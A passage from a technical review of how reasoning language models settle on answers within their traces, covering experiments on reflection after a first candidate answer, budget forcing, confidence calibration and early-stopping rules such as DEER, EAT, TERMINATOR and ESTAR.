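On all three sets, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed the altered step more often, as one would expect if difficulty is relative to the model. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate at which Gemma followed the altered step ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is an exception, with low rates despite low accuracy. Jia and Mu attribute this to its reasoning training, but for this model they altered steps in the text after the end-of-thinking token. The model could therefore still draw on an intact trace, which may be enough to explain the low rates.

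Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty. That figure comes from comparing difficulty with the kind of alteration they made, in Gemma alone, so it doesn't show that difficulty matters more than the choice of language model.

To decide the question, researchers would have to give several models from each family the same questions, with difficulty graded independently of those models. They would need to run each model at more than one level of effort, keep the traces in which the first forced answer was already right, and use one definition of settling throughout. They could then estimate how much of the variation comes from the model, from difficulty, and from particular combinations of the two, measuring the settling point both in tokens and as a share of the trace. Scalena and colleagues could start by splitting their MATH-500 results by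 level and collecting forced answers for the traces they dropped.

Such a study should also record how often each model is right without reasoning. The same question is easier for some models than for others, so if this accuracy predicts the settling point about as well as the model's identity does, much of the apparent effect of model family would be an effect of difficulty.

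## What the tokens after the answer do

*First Try Matters* has the most direct measurements of what the text after a model's answer does. The researchers collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight open-weight models on five sets of maths problems, and recorded every candidate answer the models wrote. They counted the text between one candidate and the next as one reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if both answers are correct or if the model repeats the same wrong answer, and corrective if the model goes from a wrong answer to the right one.

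Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and usually fewer than 2% were corrective. The paper reports that reflections took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The table uses the averages in the paper's appendix, which give somewhat lower token shares. The fourth column shows the net fall in wrong answers from the first candidate to the final answer.

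| Model | First candidate correct | Final answer correct | Fall in errors | Tokens after first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 20% |
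| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |

The 2% figure understates how much corrections matter because it is a share of reflections, not of traces. Suppose a model writes 23, corrects it to 22, and then restates 22 six more times. Only one of its seven reflections is corrective, but that one changes the result. Magistral-Small wrote an average of 9.3 candidates per trace on MATH-500, so restatements can easily make up most of the count.

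The gains also differ between benchmarks. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy rose by 6.0 points on Olympiad Bench and 3.8 on MATH-500, but by only 2.1 on AIME 2025 and 0.6 on both AIME 2024 and AMC. The form of the answers may be one reason. AIME answers are whole numbers, while many on Olympiad Bench and MATH-500 are expressions or have several parts, so a first candidate there may be incomplete or badly written rather than mathematically wrong. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found something similar in DeepSeek-R1, where checking after an answer fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the formatting.

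The token counts support the idea that difficulty mainly affects the reasoning before the first candidate answer. All eight models wrote at least four times as many tokens before that answer on AIME 2025 as on the easier MATH-500. After it, six of the eight wrote at most 62% more on AIME 2025. Magistral-Small, for example, wrote about 5,900 tokens after its first candidate on MATH-500 and 6,400 on AIME 2025.

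These results depend on a language model finding the candidates. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they checked, but they saw only those the model had found. If it missed wrong early answers, first candidates would appear to be correct more often than they were. The results also depend on how reflection is defined. *FoE* (2026), whose title also favours a model's first solution, counts only passages in which the model explicitly checks or doubts its work, whereas *First Try Matters* would also count a second solution written from scratch.

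Checking may work differently on tasks without a single right answer. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight commercial and open-weight models to invent trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test whether people think past an obvious wrong answer. Only 59 of the first 256 questions were valid. The models then explained what was wrong with the failed ones and tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could only rise or stay the same because only failed questions got another attempt. For 97 of the 120 first-round failures with an assigned cause, the second attempt had the same kind of fault. The models reflected in separate prompts, not inside a reasoning trace, so these results are only indirect evidence about what models do within a trace.

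### Damaging the later text

If the text after the commitment boundary doesn't affect the answer, changing that text shouldn't change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025. They altered a fixed share of the numbers in one part of a trace, raising or lowering each by 1 to 5, and then forced the model to answer. In one condition, the model received the trace only up to the boundary, with numbers altered in that part. In the other, it received the whole trace, with numbers altered only after the boundary.

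| Share of numbers damaged | Same answer, damage before the boundary | Same answer, damage after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because damage after the boundary is easier for the model to withstand than damage before it, which leaves nothing intact to work from. After the boundary, the model still has all of its earlier reasoning, and that reasoning alone was enough to reproduce the final answer in every trace the researchers kept.

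Even with this advantage, 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong, so the later text can evidently affect the answer. Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that the steps after the boundary have little or no influence on the answer holds when those steps are removed, but not when their numbers are changed. The model may simply copy the wrong numbers, since a trace often restates its result near the end, and the changes could turn a restated 70 into 73.

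In a useful third condition, the researchers would damage only the numbers before the boundary. If clearly more than 61% of answers then survived 20% damage, the later text would be giving the model a usable second version of the reasoning.

### Making a model continue

Researchers can also test the value of later reasoning by adding more of it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, then controlled the length of its traces with a method called budget forcing. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains that the operator can shorten a trace by ending it at a set limit, as with the Qwen3 models, or lengthen it by blocking the end-of-thinking token and adding "Wait" instead.

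Lengthening the traces raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. Mo and colleagues cite this as evidence that a finished answer can appear in a trace before the reasoning is finished. This evidence is weak because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two more correct answers.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, separated the two parts of the method. The clear relationship between length and accuracy came mostly from cutting traces short, which lowers accuracy. Adding "Wait" had less consistent effects. The accuracy of the s1 model rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth, because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. Wu then ran four other models on AIME 2024 three more times:

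| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The one model in the table that writes long reasoning traces gained nothing and rarely changed its answer. The others gained up to 3.3 points, but they had solved few of the problems to begin with. DeepSeek-V3 usually responded to the second "Wait" by repeating its previous response word for word.

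Later experiments on small models were also discouraging. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), repeatedly forcing R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to continue lengthened its traces from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily. The paper attributes the drop to extra tokens that often overwrite useful partial work. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that a Qwen3.5-4B model trained with a fixed token budget used more tokens after a "Wait" but did not regain the ability to benefit from them. Training can make some difference. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the paper's own method held up better than the models it was compared with through two, four and six forced continuations, then got worse at eight.

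When budget forcing makes a model reason past the point where it would have stopped, the model sometimes corrects its answer. This is weaker evidence about the checking a model does unprompted, which comes before that point. If models tend to stop once further checking is unlikely to help, the gains from forced continuations will underestimate the value of the earlier checking.

### Better-calibrated confidence

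Later reasoning could improve the model's estimate of whether its answer is right, even if the answer doesn't change. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence along with each answer. Confidence here is a number or phrase the model writes, not the probability of an answer token.

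Across six datasets, reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without long reasoning traces in 33 of 36 comparisons. The evidence is probably a little narrower than that, because the published results for QwQ and Qwen3 are identical to three decimal places on every dataset, which makes one set look like a copy of the other.

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut traces at every tenth of their length and asked the model for an answer and its confidence. They used two sets of trivia questions on which reasoning changes accuracy little. Calibration generally improved over the course of reasoning models' traces, but not in models without long traces. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the correct forced answer, "Cleisthenes", at every point. Its confidence rose when it wrote that Cleisthenes had created the Council of 500, fell when it considered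 Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. Because the answer never changed, the last-switch measure counts the whole trace as coming after the decision, but the model's confidence still changed with what it wrote.

The researchers also edited this model's traces and had it answer again. The table shows its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. TriviaQA and NonambigQA are the two sets of trivia questions.

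| What the model received | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA error | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| Trace without phrases such as "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 50.0% | 0.262 |
| Trace without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 50.0% | 0.341 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 45.7% | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning trace left accuracy almost unchanged but made calibration about as bad as with no trace. This is the best evidence that text with no effect on the answer can still be useful.

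How it does so is less clear. Working through alternatives may give the model information about its answer, or the model may report high confidence whenever the preceding text contains no doubts. Removing only the hedging phrases also increased the error, which suggests that the wording has some effect. Yoon and colleagues also found that adding "Wait" at the end did not reliably improve calibration. They edited whole traces, so their results don't isolate the effect of the text after the last switch. To measure that effect directly, one could ask for the model's confidence at the last switch and again at the end of the trace, and compare both with its accuracy.

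### Explanations and training

The tokens after an answer might also give the model material for the explanation it writes to the user. This is plausible because a model that has checked a result in two ways can present the clearer one, but direct evidence is lacking. In the closest study, *First Try Matters*, the researchers prepared training data by cutting traces at a candidate answer and having the model write its response from there. They checked only whether the final answer matched, not whether the explanation was as good. A test would need graders to compare explanations written after the first candidate with those written after the full trace, without knowing which was which.

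The researchers' main training experiment gives more evidence that models reflect because of how they were trained. They took traces that ended with the correct answer and contained it as a candidate more than six times. They made six datasets by cutting the traces at the first candidate, then at the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one cut at the sixth candidate, which had the most reflection, had only 3,405 questions, while the one cut at the first had 6,754. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset.

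With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on six candidates instead of one raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points, and corrections during reflection for the other 0.3. The reflection in the training data therefore helped mainly by improving the models' first answers, and the 5,636 more tokens of reflection they wrote per trace added very little. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the total gain was similar at 3.8 points, but corrections during reflection contributed more of it, at 1.15 points.

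The researchers suggest that reflection exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it. One could train another model on several separate solutions to each question, with no reflection between them. If its first answers improved as much, the variety of solutions would be the likely cause.

Training on more examples of self-correction did not make models better at it. The researchers varied the share of training traces that contained a corrective reflection from 0% to 100%, using the same 6,000 problems each time. When a candidate answer was wrong, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved the first answer. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter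 one, but raised the accuracy added by reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

A model may learn to recheck settled answers by imitating only a small number of examples. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that a distilled version of R1 and s1.1-32B, a model fine-tuned on a few curated examples, used the word "wait" in similar ways. The word more often introduced a revision before the largest jump in the answer's probability, whereas after the jump it more often introduced another check of a decision the model had already made.

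Reinforcement learning could keep such a habit going even if it rarely helps. When the reward depends on the final answer and not on length, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a check that occasionally corrects a wrong answer raises the reward, and thousands of tokens of unnecessary checks don't lower it. This is a plausible explanation for why models reflect so much, but none of these experiments tested it by varying the penalty for length.

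### Why forced answers change and written ones seldom do

The results on candidate answers seem to conflict with those on forced answers. Mo and colleagues found that models often abandon an early forced answer, even after giving it several times in a row, while *First Try Matters* found that models rarely abandon an answer they have written. Both papers tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, which allows a fairly close comparison:

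| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| First forced answer given three times in a row | 50.5% |
| First candidate answer in the trace | 85.2% |
| Final answer | 90.7% and 90.8% |

The final accuracies are nearly identical, so differences in the traces or the grading probably explain little of the 35-point gap between the first two rows.

Timing is a more likely explanation. The first candidate came after an average of 1,339 tokens in traces of about 1,783, or three-quarters of the way through. In Mo and colleagues' broader set of traces, half of the first agreements came within the first tenth. A model usually writes a candidate only when its reasoning has produced an answer, but a researcher can force one at any time. Many of the later changes in forced answers therefore probably occur when the model first solves the problem, rather than when it corrects an earlier solution.

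If this explanation is right, a model forced to answer just after it states a candidate should give that same candidate. The training data for *First Try Matters* fits this prediction. When the researchers cut traces at a candidate and had the model answer, its answer differed from the candidate in fewer than 0.5% of cases. But those traces had all reached the correct final answer and repeated it many times, which made disagreement unlikely. The same test on unselected traces, especially ones whose first candidate was wrong, would be more informative.

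The conflict is also smaller on questions the model can answer with little working. Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer never changed in about half of the multiple-choice traces across all their models, but it usually changed on numeric problems. When forced to answer early, a model may be able to answer a multiple-choice question from what it already knows, but it may have to guess on a numeric problem because it hasn't done the calculation yet.

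Forced answers can still settle before the model writes a candidate. In Brown and colleagues' traces from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the forced answer typically became correct and stable about a fifth of the way through. On the same benchmark, the larger Qwen3-8B wrote its first candidate about halfway through. The models differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the order matches the clock example. Unlike the last switch, a candidate is visible as soon as the model writes it.

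Stopping at a written candidate is still not always safe. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's first candidate was wrong in 14.8% of traces and its final answer in 9.2%, so the later reasoning removed more than a third of the errors. For this reason, the stopping method in *First Try Matters* lets the model continue to a third candidate on some questions.

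## Rules for deciding when to stop

Nobody can locate the last switch until the trace has ended, so a rule for early stopping has to work from what the model has written so far. Most published rules share one form. At each checkpoint i, such as the end of a sentence, the rule computes a score sᵢ that should rise as the answer settles. It ends the trace at the first checkpoint where the score reaches a threshold λ:

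τ = min{ i : sᵢ ≥ λ }.

Some rules stop a model's reasoning when a score reaches a threshold. If the score never reaches it, the model ends the trace itself. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes several rules in this form, with scores based on activation probes, confidence and entropy. Entropy falls as a model becomes surer, so an entropy-based rule stops the reasoning when the score drops below the threshold.

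The simplest score is the number of tokens generated so far, which gives every question the same limit. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, tested a similar idea by cutting the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at fixed shares of their length. After 20% of the reasoning, the model still gave the right answer to 60.8% of the MATH-500 problems it had solved with the full trace, but to only 35.1% of the GPQA questions. A cut that suits one set of questions comes too early for another, so most rules rely on signs in the individual trace instead.

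A looser threshold saves more tokens but usually lowers accuracy, so each rule's results depend on where its threshold is set. Most published results come from the researchers who proposed the rule and chose its threshold.

### Agreement among forced answers

Liu and Wang propose a rule that makes the model answer at the end of every sentence of its reasoning and stops once k answers in a row are the same. The rule requires no training and no access to the model's probabilities or activations. The operator only has to be able to cut a reasoning trace and continue it.

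The table shows the accuracy with the full trace, the accuracy with the rule, and the share of tokens saved.

| Questions | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, full / stopped | Tokens saved | QwQ-32B, full / stopped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% / 38.4% | 37% | 41.6% / 43.0% | 45% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% / 87.6% | 18% | 96.8% / 89.0% | 55% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% / 55.0% | 75% | 98.0% / 59.0% | 77% |
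| AIME 2024 | 73.3% / 13.3% | 82% | 76.7% / 20.0% | 81% |

The rule works well on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning. On the harder maths problems, it removes at least three-quarters of the tokens but severely lowers accuracy. The paper's abstract reports "little or no accuracy drop" for its methods, but that is not true of this rule on MATH-500 or AIME. This is probably because early agreement often forms on a placeholder or an intermediate quantity, as Mo and colleagues found.

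CertaIndex, the method from which Mo and colleagues took one of their two wordings, forces answers at fixed token intervals instead of at the ends of sentences. Later papers also call its stopping rule Dynasor. When Yang and colleagues required three matching answers, the rule saved 7% to 16% of the tokens on three models, and accuracy fell by at most half a point. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, required eight matching answers and found that the rule saved many tokens but lost significant accuracy. A stricter requirement should make the rule stop later, so the effect of the number of matching answers evidently depends heavily on the spacing between them, the wording of the prompt and the model. Both papers also propose rival rules.

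### Confidence at the word "Wait"

Yang and colleagues' own rule, called DEER (dynamic early exit in reasoning), considers stopping only when the model is about to change direction. It takes the word "Wait" as the sign of this and proceeds as follows:

1. The model reasons until it produces "Wait".
2. The rule holds the word back and inserts a prompt for the final answer, ending with the opening of an answer box.
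3. The model writes a trial answer, which is a forced answer by another name, and the rule computes the model's confidence in it.
4. If the confidence is above 0.95, the rule inserts the end-of-thinking token and the model writes its answer. Otherwise the rule deletes the trial answer, and the model carries on reasoning from the same place.

In one of the paper's examples, a model has three corners of a parallelogram, (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4), and must find x + y for the fourth corner (x, y), where x > 7. At the first "Wait", the trial answer is 6 + (−1), with a confidence of 0.73. At the second, it is 10, with confidence 0.53. The model then tries a different pair of diagonals, and at the next check the trial answer is 17, with confidence 0.9993. The rule ends the trace there, and 17 is correct.

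If the trial answer has n tokens, and mₜ is the highest probability the model gives to any token at position t, the confidence is

C = (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)^(1/n).

This is a geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens. It can also hide a low-probability token. If a model gives nine tokens in a ten-token answer a probability of 1 and the remaining token a probability of 0.6, then C = 0.6^(1/10), or slightly over 0.95, and DEER would stop. In a single-token answer, a probability of 0.6 would give a confidence of 0.6, and the model would keep reasoning.

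In the clock example, DEER and an agreement rule can stop the same trace at different places. The right answer is B. The agreement rule starts counting after the first sentence.

| Step | Forced answer | Confidence | Matching answers in a row | Which rule stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 0.51 | 1 | |
| 2 | D | 0.46 | 2 | Agreement, if two are enough |
| 3 | B | 0.44 | 1 | |
| 4 | B | 0.89 | 2 | |
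| 5 | B | 0.87 | 3 | Agreement, if it needs three |
| 6 | B | 0.97 | 4 | DEER, because the next word is "Wait" |

An agreement rule that needs two matching answers stops after step 2 with the wrong answer, D. One that needs three stops after step 5 with B. DEER can stop at only one point, when the model is about to begin step 7 with "Wait". The confidence in B is then 0.97, so DEER ends the trace after step 6. It keeps one more sentence than the three-answer rule but makes the model answer once instead of five times. If the model had opened step 7 with "Let me check this", DEER would have let the trace run to its end.

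The choice of trigger word affects how often a model stops early and how many tokens that saves. On MATH-500, Yang and colleagues compared "Wait" with "Alternatively" for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which scored 88.6% with full traces averaging 3,815 tokens. "Wait" split a trace into about 15 pieces and allowed an early stop on 87.6% of the problems, which saved 33% of the tokens and gave an accuracy of 89.6%. "Alternatively" split a trace into about five pieces and allowed an early stop on only 54.8% of the problems, which saved 27% of the tokens and gave an accuracy of 90.8%.

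Across eleven models, Yang and colleagues report traces that are 19.1% to 80.1% shorter on average, with accuracy 0.3 to 5.0 points higher. They present three models in detail, averaging over GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, DEER | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 69.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.8% | 83.7% | 42.9% |
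| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 84.0% | 19.1% |

Averages hide some losses in accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-14B fell from 60.1% to 57.6%, and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 made one more error on each of the two sets the researchers tried. The baselines may also contain a copying error, because Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B have the same accuracy and average length on MATH-500 (93.8% and 4,508 tokens).

DEER's shorter reasoning probably gave better answers partly because the researchers capped each output at 16,384 tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 13,765 tokens on AIME 2024, so many of its traces must have come close to the cap or hit it. A model that runs out of tokens gives no answer and gets no credit. In one of the paper's examples, the model without DEER finds the right answer, then gets stuck in an endless cycle of checks and never gives it. The gain in accuracy was also larger with tighter caps. DEER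 is useful to an operator who must cap output, but these gains don't show that the extra reasoning made the model's answers worse.

Confidence is also less reliable in some models than in others. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. According to the paper, DEER's original setup therefore also required the model to produce the end-of-thinking token unprompted after the trial answer, a condition missing from the algorithm printed by Yang and colleagues. In the paper's separate tests of the two conditions on MATH-500, the token alone gave higher accuracy than confidence alone. The model learned in training when to end its reasoning, so whether it produces the token may carry information that the answer's probabilities lack.

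### Entropy after the end-of-thinking token

DEER makes the model write a whole trial answer at each check. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, propose a cheaper signal that requires no answer at all. After each paragraph, their rule adds the end-of-thinking token to a copy of the trace, usually followed by "Final answer:", and looks at the model's probabilities for the next token. It summarises them by their entropy,

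H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and higher if the probability is spread over several. With two equally likely tokens it is 0.69, and with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.06.

The rule stops when the entropy has become steady, which need not mean that it is low. It keeps a running mean M and a running variance V, which it updates after each paragraph:

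M ← (1 − α)M + αH

V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)².

The constant α, typically 0.2, sets how quickly earlier paragraphs lose weight. The trace ends when V, corrected for the short history in the first few paragraphs, falls below a threshold δ. If a model stayed evenly split between two options, its entropy would remain at 0.69, so V would shrink towards zero and the rule would end the trace even though the model had not chosen. *The Zero-Step Thinking* describes another entropy rule that avoids this by stopping when the average entropy itself is low enough.

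EAT saved 12% to 22% of the tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without losing accuracy. The main comparison is with a fixed token limit for every question, so these figures are not directly comparable with savings measured against full traces. On MATH-500, EAT did about as well as a confidence score like DEER's, computed over five answer tokens, while using about a fifth of the computation. Each EAT check takes roughly as much computation as generating one extra token.

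The entropy of a single token can be close to zero even when a model is undecided between two answers, if both begin with the same token. Scalena and colleagues had to discard traces because of this problem. Wang, McInerney and colleagues expect the signal to be less informative for code, where the first token is a poor predictor of the program that follows.

EAT also tends not to stop early on questions the model can't solve. On many such GPQA questions, the entropy never became steady, so the model used its whole budget of 10,000 tokens. The researchers therefore report their GPQA savings only for questions the model eventually answered correctly more than 80% of the time. An operator can't select those questions in advance, and unsolvable questions waste the most tokens.

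An advantage of EAT is that a different model can compute the entropy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model successfully stopped a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, running locally, read the trace of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as it arrived. On three AIME problems, stopping Claude at the point the small model indicated would have saved at least a minute per problem. Monitoring a provider's model this way works only if the provider shows customers the raw trace, and many don't.

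Liu and Wang also use the end-of-thinking token, but they make the model more likely to produce it instead of deciding for the model. They noticed that the token is often among the ten most likely at the end of a sentence but loses to words such as "wait" and "but". Let y be the model's raw scores for all tokens, before it turns them into probabilities. The method raises the score y\* of the end-of-thinking token:

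y\* ← y\* + α(max(y) − mean(y)).

The term in brackets is larger when one token's score stands out, so the end-of-thinking token gets a larger boost when the model is more certain about the next token. For example, if the top score is 20 above the mean and α is 0.1, the end-of-thinking token's score rises by 2, which multiplies its odds against any other token by e², or about 7.

The results were erratic. On MATH-500, the adjustment halved the length of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces but cut its accuracy from 91% to 68%. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell by only two points, but its traces grew 2% longer. One weakness of the method is that a model can predict the next token, such as "but", with high certainty while its answer is still uncertain.

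### Written candidate answers

A rule can also wait until the model writes an answer on its own, using the number of candidate answers so far as the score. This avoids the placeholders that models often give when forced to answer early. However, the rule needs a way to recognise candidates while the model is writing, which is difficult because a trace can contain many numbers that aren't answers.

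In *First Try Matters*, Kang and colleagues measured what reflection adds and based a stopping rule on their findings. The rule ends the trace after a candidate answer, but allows up to three candidates on questions where further reflection looks more likely to help. Across five sets of maths problems, it saved 24.5% of the tokens and lost no more than 2.9 points of accuracy.

In the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied, all the reflection after the first candidate added between 1.4 and 3.5 points, so a loss of 2.9 points would erase much of that gain, or all of it for some models. The rule can't easily do better without a way to identify which first candidates are wrong, and neither the number of candidates nor the question itself provides one.

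### Activation probes

An activation probe can run on every token without interrupting the model, because the model already computes the activations as it generates text. The probe needs access to the model's internals and finished traces for training, and researchers have to train a new one for each model.

Rules differ in what their probes predict. Boppana and colleagues' probe gives a probability for each of the four options in a multiple-choice question, and reasoning stops when one of them is high enough. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. The larger saving on MMLU fits their finding that the probe could predict answers much earlier on MMLU than on GPQA Diamond.

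Datta and colleagues report that stopping rules, including one based on a probe, reduced Qwen3-4B's token use by about 500 tokens per query and lowered its score by under 2 points.

Scalena and colleagues also tried to stop traces with a probe, but on the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic their rule lost 11 points of accuracy and saved only 6% of the tokens. These puzzles produced many more mid-guesses than the other questions did, so the rule may have lost accuracy by stopping when the probe detected confidence in a temporary answer rather than the final one. The small saving suggests that the rule also missed most of its chances to stop safely, or that there were few.

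Liu and Wang trained a probe, Learn-to-Stop, to predict directly whether the model's answer has stabilized. They labelled each sentence in a set of training traces "stop" if the answer forced after that sentence stayed the same for the rest of the trace, and "continue" otherwise. The probe is an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward, so it can respond to how the activations change as well as to their current state. The labels depend only on the model's own final answer, so labelling doesn't require knowing the correct one.

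Learn-to-Stop lost much less accuracy than the agreement rule but saved fewer tokens. With QwQ-32B on MATH-500, it saved 32% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, while the agreement rule saved 77% and accuracy fell to 59%. On GSM8K, Learn-to-Stop saved 44% and lost 0.2 points of accuracy. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500, however, it saved only 10% and lost 5 points.

Other probes predict whether the current answer is correct. *The Zero-Step Thinking* describes a small neural network that takes the activation at step i and outputs the score directly. Training this probe requires correct answers for the training questions, but it could in principle let a model continue reasoning after settling on a wrong answer, where a probe that predicts stability would stop it.

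### Learned exit points

Some newer rules learn where to stop from reasoning traces in which researchers have marked the ideal stopping point. For TERMINATOR, Nagle and colleagues define that point as the first place where the model's reasoning reaches its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model derives 23, corrects it to 22 and then checks 22 twice, the ideal stopping point is the first derivation of 22.

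The researchers used a second reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, to mark where the final answer first appeared in tens of thousands of traces, because simple text matching had produced too many false positives. The model extracted the final answer from each trace, found the passage, and verified the match, trying again if it had picked the wrong one. The training data covered maths, science and programming.

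The probe is a copy of the reasoning model's last layer with a small classifier on top. For every token, it predicts whether the final answer has already appeared. A single prediction can be wrong, so TERMINATOR stops only when most of the last ten predictions are positive. On the test traces, the predicted position was typically within a few tokens of the one the researchers had marked.

TERMINATOR shortened the traces of two Qwen3 and two Ministral models by 14% to 55% on average across MATH-500, AIME 2025, HumanEval (programming tasks) and GPQA. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and test, no other rule that Nagle and colleagues tried gave both higher accuracy and shorter traces. On MATH-500 problems, TERMINATOR cut Qwen3-8B's average response time from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, although running the probe slowed token generation by about 11%.

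The rule transfers less well to kinds of problems it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on programming problems shortened GPQA traces by just 4%. Accuracy on GPQA was slightly higher with this version than with one trained on science questions, probably because it rarely stopped the reasoning early.

TERMINATOR's task is also harder than the definition suggests, because the marks depend on how the trace ended. When a model writes 23, the probe has to predict whether 23 will survive later checks. TERMINATOR shows that cutting each trace at the marked position keeps accuracy level, but that position already takes any later correction into account.

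Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ESTAR*, begin with a condition for stopping safely. Let pₜ be the probabilities of the possible answers if reasoning stopped at token t, and let γₜ be the lead of the most likely answer over the next. The expected amount by which these probabilities will still move before the trace ends is

TVₜ = E[ Σ |pₖ₊₁ − pₖ| ], summed over k from t to the end,

where the bars add up the changes over all answers. The rule is to stop when TVₜ ≤ cγₜ, for some small constant c.

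Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.8 and another has 0.2. For the second to catch up, the first must lose 0.3 and the second must gain 0.3, a total movement of 0.6, which equals the lead. If the expected movement is only a twentieth of that, then by Markov's inequality the chance that the actual movement reaches 0.6 is at most one in twenty. The constant c in the condition is therefore an upper limit on the risk that the leading answer changes.

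Unlike most stopping scores, this condition concerns what would happen if the model continued. But TVₜ depends on text the model hasn't written yet, so it has to be estimated. ESTAR-LITE, the simpler version of the method, does this indirectly by using a LightGBM classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to predict whether stopping now would preserve the final answer. Its inputs include the current probabilities of the answers, how often the leading answer has changed, and how quickly the model's confidence is rising. The rule stops the model when the prediction stays at 0.9 or higher for a few checks.

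| Questions | Accuracy, full / stopped | Tokens, full / stopped |
|---|---|---|
| USMLE (medical exam) | 77.5% / 76.8% | 2,412 / 549 |
| JAMA (clinical cases) | 57.5% / 56.6% | 2,423 / 419 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.1% / 59.5% | 3,882 / 1,695 |
| MATH-500 | 94.0% / 93.2% | 3,951 / 2,019 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% / 66.7% | 6,123 / 3,045 |

These results are for Qwen3-8B, and the loss on AIME is one problem out of 30. ESTAR-LITE removed more than three-quarters of the tokens on the medical questions, which are multiple-choice, and about half on the two maths sets, where the model has to calculate its answer. The classifier was not trained on GPQA questions, so the GPQA row is the best evidence that it generalises.

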